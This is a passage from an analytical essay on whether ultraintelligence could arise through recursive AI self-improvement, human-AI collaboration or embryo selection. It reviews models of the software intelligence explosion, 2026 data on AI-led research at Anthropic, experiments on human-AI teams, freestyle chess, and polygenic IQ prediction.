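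The time each generation takes matters as much. Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, described a "speed explosion" in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers, so they speed up too. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling also brings a 10 per cent gain in intelligence, as Chalmers supposes, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. He says that physics would impose a limit, but he doubts that human brains are close to it.

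The four-year estimate assumes that design work consists entirely of thinking. Designers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. If each generation brought a 10 per cent gain but took twice as long as the one before, ability would still have no ceiling, but after a hundred generations the next would take too long for anyone to live to see it.

### A threshold for software

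Software is easier to improve quickly than chips because a new program does not require a new factory. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore asked in 2025 whether AI systems could set off an explosion by improving only their own software, on a fixed stock of hardware. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

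The reason is easiest to see in a standard economic model of research. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the current research effort. Then

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In this model r = λ/β. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more research effort, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

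If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take the following number of months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

The model already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. At the threshold, better software adds research effort just fast enough to offset this growing difficulty.

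Davidson and Thomas Houlden later put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range includes both a rapid explosion and progress that soon slows, and the median is close enough to the threshold of 1 that a modest error would change which one to expect. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, found that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also ranged from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above. The available measures of research effort and its results were very imperfect.

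Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Some of this acceleration comes from a single jump in speed when AI systems take over the research. Davidson and Houlden estimate that progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. At eight times the earlier pace, three years of progress takes four and a half months. That could happen even if r were slightly below 1 and progress then slowed down. Whether such a burst produced ultraintelligence would depend on how far the machines still had to go when it began.

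### Why did Engelbart not take over?

In 2008, Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools were unusually good at improving one another. The company would keep the tools to itself, use each to improve the others, and eventually outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson expected people to find the plan absurd. He pointed out that Engelbart's bootstrapping was very similar, and that Engelbart had not taken over the world. Engelbart's laboratory lost staff and funding in the 1970s, and other organisations made most of the money from its ideas.

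Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The mouse and the screen saved a little time, but people still did nearly all the hard thinking about the next tool, with the same brains as before. A machine that improves its own thinking improves the ability it uses to design the next improvement.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each fission causes 0.9 further fissions on average, one fission leads to ten in all before the reaction dies out. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. Above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something else changes. A self-improving laboratory could therefore keep making progress for years and still be below the threshold of 1.

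I think most readers would accept this as an explanation of why Engelbart's laboratory did not produce an intelligence explosion. But Hanson still has a good point about the present. As long as people do some indispensable part of AI research, the process depends on brains that don't improve, as it did at Engelbart's laboratory, and faster tools for everything else will help less and less.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky offered evidence that returns on better brains do not fall off sharply. Over a few million years, the brains of human ancestors grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to three or four times as large, while evolution did not get much better at improving them. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, progress should have nearly stopped long before brains reached human ability. This is some evidence about how far brains can improve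 beyond a chimpanzee's, and weaker evidence about how far they can improve beyond a human's. It provides little evidence about how hard the improvements are for a designer who has to understand them.

### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth, and that its defenders have not offered strong enough evidence for it. Good ideas usually become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

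The chip example weakens the argument less than it seems to. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. That is roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers, far above a threshold of 1. If chips had been the researchers, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, chip-making would have sped up enormously. Cunningham and colleagues note that in most industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, progress does not sustain itself and steady growth needs more and more researchers, but the product does not do the research in those industries.

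Thorstad replies that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. If the same is true of research, each doubling of hardware produces a smaller proportional gain in the ability to design the next machine.

This objection is strong, but Chalmers's point about scales applies to it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means the stronger player can expect about ten times the weaker player's score, whatever their ratings. A steady gain of 400 points per decade is linear on the rating scale and exponential in the odds. Neither description shows how much a better chess player would contribute to the design of chess programs. To find out whether AI progress makes further progress faster, one has to measure how better AI affects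 AI research, and nobody had much data on that before 2025.

### Experiments and chips

AI researchers spend much of their budget on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, and only 10 per cent went into final training runs. If a laboratory gained a million brilliant artificial researchers but no more chips, they would have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

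Better researchers would presumably waste fewer experiments, but no one knows how far thinking can replace experiments. One study tried to estimate this from changes in prices, but it was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive.

A mathematical example in their appendix shows how hardware could stop an explosion. Suppose that ability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power used for training, but that any efficiency above the level of the computing power is useless. With 100 units of computing power, raising the efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference without more chips. This is an extreme case, but past improvements in algorithms seem to have helped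 large training runs more than small ones. The appendix also suggests a more hopeful explanation for this pattern, which is that researchers expected more chips every year and so had reason to look for methods that suited larger training runs. Researchers stuck with the same chips might look for different methods and find them.

The same kind of limit can arise inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times faster, the total falls only from 100 hours to 50.05. Training speeds up quickly at first, but never to more than twice its original speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a program run faster, and less where it takes many, such as choosing a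 new design for the whole model.

Companies usually address a shortage of chips by spending more money. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes the next models more capable. This loop can work even if the software loop on its own is too weak, but it is slower because it depends on factories, power stations and customers. It also depends on local acceptance of data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

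### AI research by AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its own research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

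The rise in six months is striking, but it measures Claude's share of the work, not the pace of progress. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because people still have to supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two weaknesses in the measurement that Anthropic acknowledged, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

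Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engelbart's laboratory was in the same situation, with a much less capable tool. Anthropic could have Claude review the code too, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust its reviews.

Anthropic has also considered the possibility that the trend will stall. It thinks this unlikely because the trend has not flattened so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is a weak reason, because growth that will later level off looks much like exponential growth in its early stages.

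Estimates of how much AI helps researchers differ widely. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview model, released in April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity increase. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported increases of between 1.4 and 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and an influential 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

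Results from tests of research ability are also mixed. Anthropic compared decisions its researchers made at work with those Claude would have made. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but they solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company is unlikely to devote that much computing power to something useless, but the figure does not measure what OpenAI gained from it.

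### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their model, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines without causing an explosion, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough or a bottleneck limited progress. This contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

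They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The loop has three links. A more capable model adds to research effort. More research effort improves the algorithms, and they estimate that the two have grown at the same rate, each about tripling every year. Better algorithms then raise the index, by about 7 points for every tripling in efficiency. If one extra point adds a proportion x to research effort, it comes back as about 6.5x points. The process speeds itself up if that is more than the one point it began with:

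1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

A model that scores one point higher would therefore have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model had that effect.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown convincingly that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the gain is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. For the gain to be 15 per cent a point, engineers would have to be about nine times as productive.

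Nine per cent is probably too high. With METR's survey figures, it would be between 2 and 4 per cent. Research also needs computing power. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one estimate of spending on model training suggests, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

The threshold itself is uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates vary from 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs to 10 times a year when one counts every part of the process. If research effort triples each year and everything else stays the same, the threshold changes as follows:

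| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent would be enough on the highest estimate, but 2 to 4 per cent would be too little on any of the estimates. The conclusion that the loop was too weak over this period therefore looks fairly safe, though not certain.

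That conclusion is much less safe for the future, because the average doesn't show when the gains came. Moving between two models that can barely write a working program does little for research, but a few more points may let a model take over a whole task. If the fourfold increase had all come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have averaged 19 per cent a point, above the central threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The rise in Anthropic's "leads" figure fits this, but confirming it would take careful measurements of a series of models.

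An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, but improve much more slowly at work that takes months to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all areas. A narrow acceleration would satisfy Chalmers's version of the argument, with programming as the ability that amplifies itself, but the machine would still fall well short of Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a method that helps with all kinds of work, such as a way of learning from very few examples. Good's argument would then be much more likely to succeed, because a machine that could learn any subject quickly would not need people to build a separate test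 for each one.

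## How well people work with machines: the evidence

If people became good enough at working with machines, a person using tools might become ultraintelligent without any machine having to design a better machine. Hundreds of experiments have now measured how well people work with AI, although most used a far lower standard than Good's.

### Three comparisons

An experimenter can compare a person working with a machine against the same person unaided, the machine alone, or whichever of those two scores higher. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain over the unaided person "human augmentation" and a gain over both the person and the machine "human-AI synergy". Augmentation does not show that the person contributes anything. For example, a clerk does long division far better with a calculator than without one, but anybody else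 using the calculator would do as well.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs, with advice from a machine. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Team minus person | Team minus machine | Team minus better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
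| Birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |

With the hotel reviews, people did much better with the machine's help, but the machine did better alone than the two did together. With the birds, the team did better than either people or the machine alone. Working together accounts for only 9 points of the team's 17-point lead over the machine, because people alone were already 8 points ahead of it.

People could have scored 73 per cent on the hotel reviews by always accepting the machine's answer. Each review is either genuine or fake, so when the person and the machine disagree, one of them is right, and the person has to decide which. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 48 per cent of reviews, and the machine is right in 69 per cent of those cases. The team's score implies that people chose correctly in only about 60 per cent of the disagreements.

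Improving on the machine's answers by overruling it gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99 per cent of the time and the person still 55 per cent, the machine would be wrong in about one of every 82 disagreements. A person who overruled it twice in those 82, once rightly and once wrongly, would not have improved the results.

### Freestyle chess

Some of the world's top chess players competed with computers as partners in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov recalls the hope that such partnerships would produce "the highest level of chess ever played".

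In 2005, a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments began. Anyone could enter, and players could use any help they liked, including computers, books, clubmates and grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to reach the last eight of the first event. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters on the way, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398. Without a computer, Cramton could have expected to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

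According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working beats a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working. One tournament is slim evidence for a general rule, and the winners' three computers may have mattered as much as their method. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), which used more data, also found that ability in working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional playing ability. It compared the same players' results in conventional, mixed-team and engine tournaments.

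Engines soon began to do well without human help. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the third tournament in 2006, reported that three engines playing alone had reached the tie-breaks. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* describes how an engine called Rybka, running on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves, won the qualifying round of the sixth tournament in 2007. But Rybka came sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won playing with his wife Iweta, an International Master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rajlich had written Rybka, so he probably knew better than anyone when not to trust its moves.

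*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with almost as many by engines playing alone in those years. It evaluates both groups using Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the hundred performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But the teams did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of average error.

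Engines have improved enormously since then. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, would have no chance alone in a short match against a leading engine on decent hardware. Some players say that people still contribute when teamed with an engine. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claims that people and engines research openings together, though the claim appears in an advertisement for a database of correspondence games. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days, nearly all games now end in draws. If good human guidance still made much difference, the better-guided side should win more often.

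Nobody directly measured how much the people contributed, and the hardware changed from one event to the next. Still, people with a laptop could easily outdo an engine in 2005, and two years later its successors could outscore every team in a qualifying round. The draws also suggest that chess may leave little room for anyone to improve on a modern engine, which may not be true of science or government.

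### Two reviews of the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find and analyse newer studies, all on generative AI. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a score for the machine alone.

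| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus unaided person | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team minus better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. They overlap, so the lower figures in 2026 are not good evidence that teams have got worse. In both reviews, people did better with the machine than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Picking the better of two noisy scores slightly overstates that score, so the team's true shortfall may be a little smaller.

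If scores follow the normal curve, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations would lift an average person above about 70 per cent of unaided people. To match the best of eight billion, they would need a gain of about 6.3, and Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the best. The studies weren't designed to find gains that large, and many of their tests could not have measured one. But the average gains give no sign that current tools raise ordinary people to the level of geniuses.

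Results varied widely around the averages. In the 2024 review, teams scored 0.46 above the better partner when the person was better alone, and 0.54 below when the machine was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Teams did worse than the better partner at decisions, which involved choosing from a fixed set of options. They did somewhat better than either partner at creating things such as text or images, though that gain of 0.19 could have been due to chance.

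*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in its studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems might have solved the problem. The 2026 review makes this less likely, although eight of its 54 experiments on synergy were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The 2026 review also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems it covers were no longer the best available when it appeared.

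### Programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers using AI with the same programmers working unaided, which is the easiest standard for a human-machine team to beat. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs on software they had worked on for an average of five years. Each job was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on the jobs where they could use it.

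The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought the saving had been 20 per cent. They knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later systems.

The organisation behind the trial, METR (2026), has since tried to repeat it with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part before, and their jobs now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits' jobs took 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and of those who did, between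 30 and 50 per cent held back jobs they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI but twenty without.

Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers' estimates in the 2025 trial had been.

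Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in ten months.

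Much of the rise may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, but they call even this uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much. They found little sign of cheating, since the changes became larger, not smaller. Extra days of work explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the software but by only 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, and the smaller increase could have been chance. This fits the 2025 trial, whose programmers worked on large, old projects.

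### Novices in a laboratory

A tool might help people more when they know very little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

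Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who had the models thought less of them by the end than near the beginning.

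Novices gained much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On many of the tests, the novices came close to human experts or to the models working alone, and sometimes did better. One would expect a novice who simply copied a model's answers to match the model working alone.

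Copying the models' answers was not enough in the laboratory. Someone still had to handle the cells and notice when something had gone wrong, and the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences that a novice could not recognise as wrong. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. Later models may make fewer such errors, in which case novices' results will improve because the models have improved.

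### The time it takes to check

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking a machine's version of it takes two. Even if the machine works instantly, the person can finish at most five times as many jobs. Finishing a thousand times as many would mean checking each one in 36 seconds. A faster link between brain and computer, such as an implant, might help the person read the machine's work faster, but it wouldn't necessarily help them think about it faster.

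The person can also check only one job in ten, which raises the limit from five times to fifty times, but the other nine then depend on the machine alone.

The company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and an AI system reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

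The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes as a result. He and his colleagues say this measure misses many kinds of defect, including code that will be hard to maintain. But if quality did hold up, the human reviews the company gave up had been adding little, and giving them up removed that part of the human contribution along with the limit on speed.

Researchers face the same choice. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to screen the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers for their 2026 review. Once the system was finished, the three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check 30 more. They call their own checks a "sanity check" and ask for larger independent ones.

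Some answers, such as Neptune's position or a formal proof, are quick to check, so one person can use a huge amount of machine work. But the telescope or the computer does most of the checking, and the person's judgement matters mainly in choosing the question.

### What tests of single users leave out

Engelbart would have objected to most of these experiments, because giving people a new tool for an afternoon leaves their methods and training unchanged. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the machine gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. The reviews also leave out tasks that neither the person nor the machine can do alone, because there are no separate scores to compare.

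The 2026 review offers some support for this objection. Teams that divided the work did better, compared with both the unaided person and the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because they examined many factors and the studies differed in other ways.

Practice also seems to matter. In the company study by He and colleagues, developers made about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and about twice as many after nine. An hour-long experiment would miss this. But the AI models improved during the same months, and the study could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

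People can keep some of the benefit after they stop using the machine. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, found that early chess computers made players better by giving them practice when human opponents were scarce. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so players did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

Institutions may gain more than individuals. A research institute can give each part of a problem to whichever person or machine does it best, and its members together know things that no single user knows. Expertise still matters. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports a Harvard Business School study in which 78 people used AI for work outside their own field. They were all about equally good at producing ideas, but those furthest from the field did 13 per cent worse than its experts at carrying the ideas out.

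An institute with good machines could therefore achieve far more than any one person, as institutes without them already do. To show that its people were still contributing, one would have to compare it with a large number of the same machines organised without people, since machines can also divide up a problem, and can do so without the delay of meetings.

### Would the credit belong to the person?

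If a team of one person and one machine far surpassed every human being, including experts with the usual tools, one way to find out which partner was responsible would be to replace each in turn. If almost anyone could take the person's place without loss, the machine would be responsible for nearly all of the team's success, as a calculator is for long division. If the results got much worse without one particular person, as they might have for Rajlich's team, both partners would be responsible.

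The experiments suggest that people and machines are unlikely to share credit at that level. People added most where they were already better than the machine, and the average gain there was about half a standard deviation. Such a team may do better than an expert, but only modestly. To far surpass experts, it would need a much better machine, but when the machine was the better partner, people made the results worse on average.

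A new division of labour could change this, and researchers have tested few of the possibilities. The person would also still contribute by knowing what he or she wanted from the work, but so would the owner of a docile ultraintelligent machine, who would be no cleverer than before. Tools can probably make a person better than every unaided human at a great many tasks. But for people to keep adding something as the machines improve, their own abilities would have to improve too.

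## Raising intelligence in the brain: selection, editing and implants

In the 1956 paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby dismissed the idea of breeding cleverer people because he thought the human intellect was as limited as human muscle. Good treated breeding as a fallback in case machine intelligence turned out to be limited.

Ashby's evidence was that surveys had found no one with an IQ above 200. But the people surveyed had not been bred for intelligence, so the surveys are poor evidence of what breeding could do. Similarly, a survey of wolves would not have suggested that breeding could produce a two-kilogram dog. The stronger objection to breeding is that it is slow. A child conceived in 1962 would have been about 25 before doing any original research, and one generation of breeding would not have achieved much.

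### Breeding geniuses in the 1960s

Good referred readers to R. A. McConnell's article "The Absolute Weapon" (1961) for the possibility of breeding people of greater genius than anyone yet known. Such proposals were fairly respectable among scientists at the time, despite their history. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted gifted people to marry early and have more children. Many of his followers were more interested in preventing other people from having children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law.

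Hermann Muller, a geneticist and Nobel laureate, wanted a voluntary version. In 1961 he proposed in *Science* that couples should be free to use stored sperm from outstanding men. A Californian businessman opened a sperm bank for this purpose in 1980, at first intending to use only Nobel laureates as donors. It closed in 1999 after about 200 births, none of them from a laureate's sperm.

### Choosing among embryos

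Companies now help parents choose among their own embryos based on predicted traits. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA from a few cells. A polygenic score adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait, and parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that the company Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks.

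The average benefit of choosing the top embryo is

expected gain = i × r × σ

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos scores above a random one, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the score and the quantity it predicts, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity among siblings.

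In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos from the same parents. This figure makes sense if genes account for half the variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225 and the genetic half is 112.5. About half of the genetic variance is among siblings, which leaves 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5. If the score predicted the genetic part perfectly, the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

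Real scores are much less accurate. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a large study of siblings implies that the best possible score of the usual kind would explain 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. Half of that variance is within families, so siblings' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.07, or 4.0 points. The best score available at the time explained only 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ.

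Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a score that, the company says, explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among siblings. That is a correlation of 0.44 (√0.19) between score and ability. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10.6 points (15/√2), their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

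| Score | Spread of predicted IQ among siblings (r × σ) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction of the genetic part | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Supposed maximum (14 per cent) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Earlier score (4.9 per cent) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The last row roughly agrees with a 2019 study in the journal Cell, which estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

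Nucleus claims more than the supposed maximum because it corrected for noise in the test, so its figure describes ability rather than test scores. Its data came from a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank, and luck affects scores on a short test. If only 60 per cent of the variance in test scores reflected real ability, the maximum would rise from 14 to about 23 per cent (0.14/0.6), and the best of ten could gain 7.9 points. The correction is reasonable, because parents care about ability rather than one short test, but it makes the claimed gain depend on an estimate of how noisy the test was.

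Muller's older method would raise IQ more than selecting by any of these scores. A sperm donor with an IQ of 160 is 60 points above average. If half of that advantage, 30 points, is genetic, he would pass on half of it, so his children with women of average IQ would gain about 15 points. Few couples want this, because the husband would not be the child's biological father.

### Fourteen points or seven?

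Nucleus advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who did not use the score would get a random embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. Turley (2021) argues that the relevant measure for a customer is the gain over a random embryo, which is about 7 points in this case.

Individual children would vary widely around that average. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent adult only about 64 per cent of the time. About one in four children chosen from ten embryos would still be less intelligent than the couple's average child. A week before Nucleus announced its new score, an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

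The chosen embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that using the best polygenic score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos could add about 3 IQ points. Accounting for the number of eggs and the losses in two groups of real patients lowered the estimate to 0.39 of a point for one group and 0.68 for the other.

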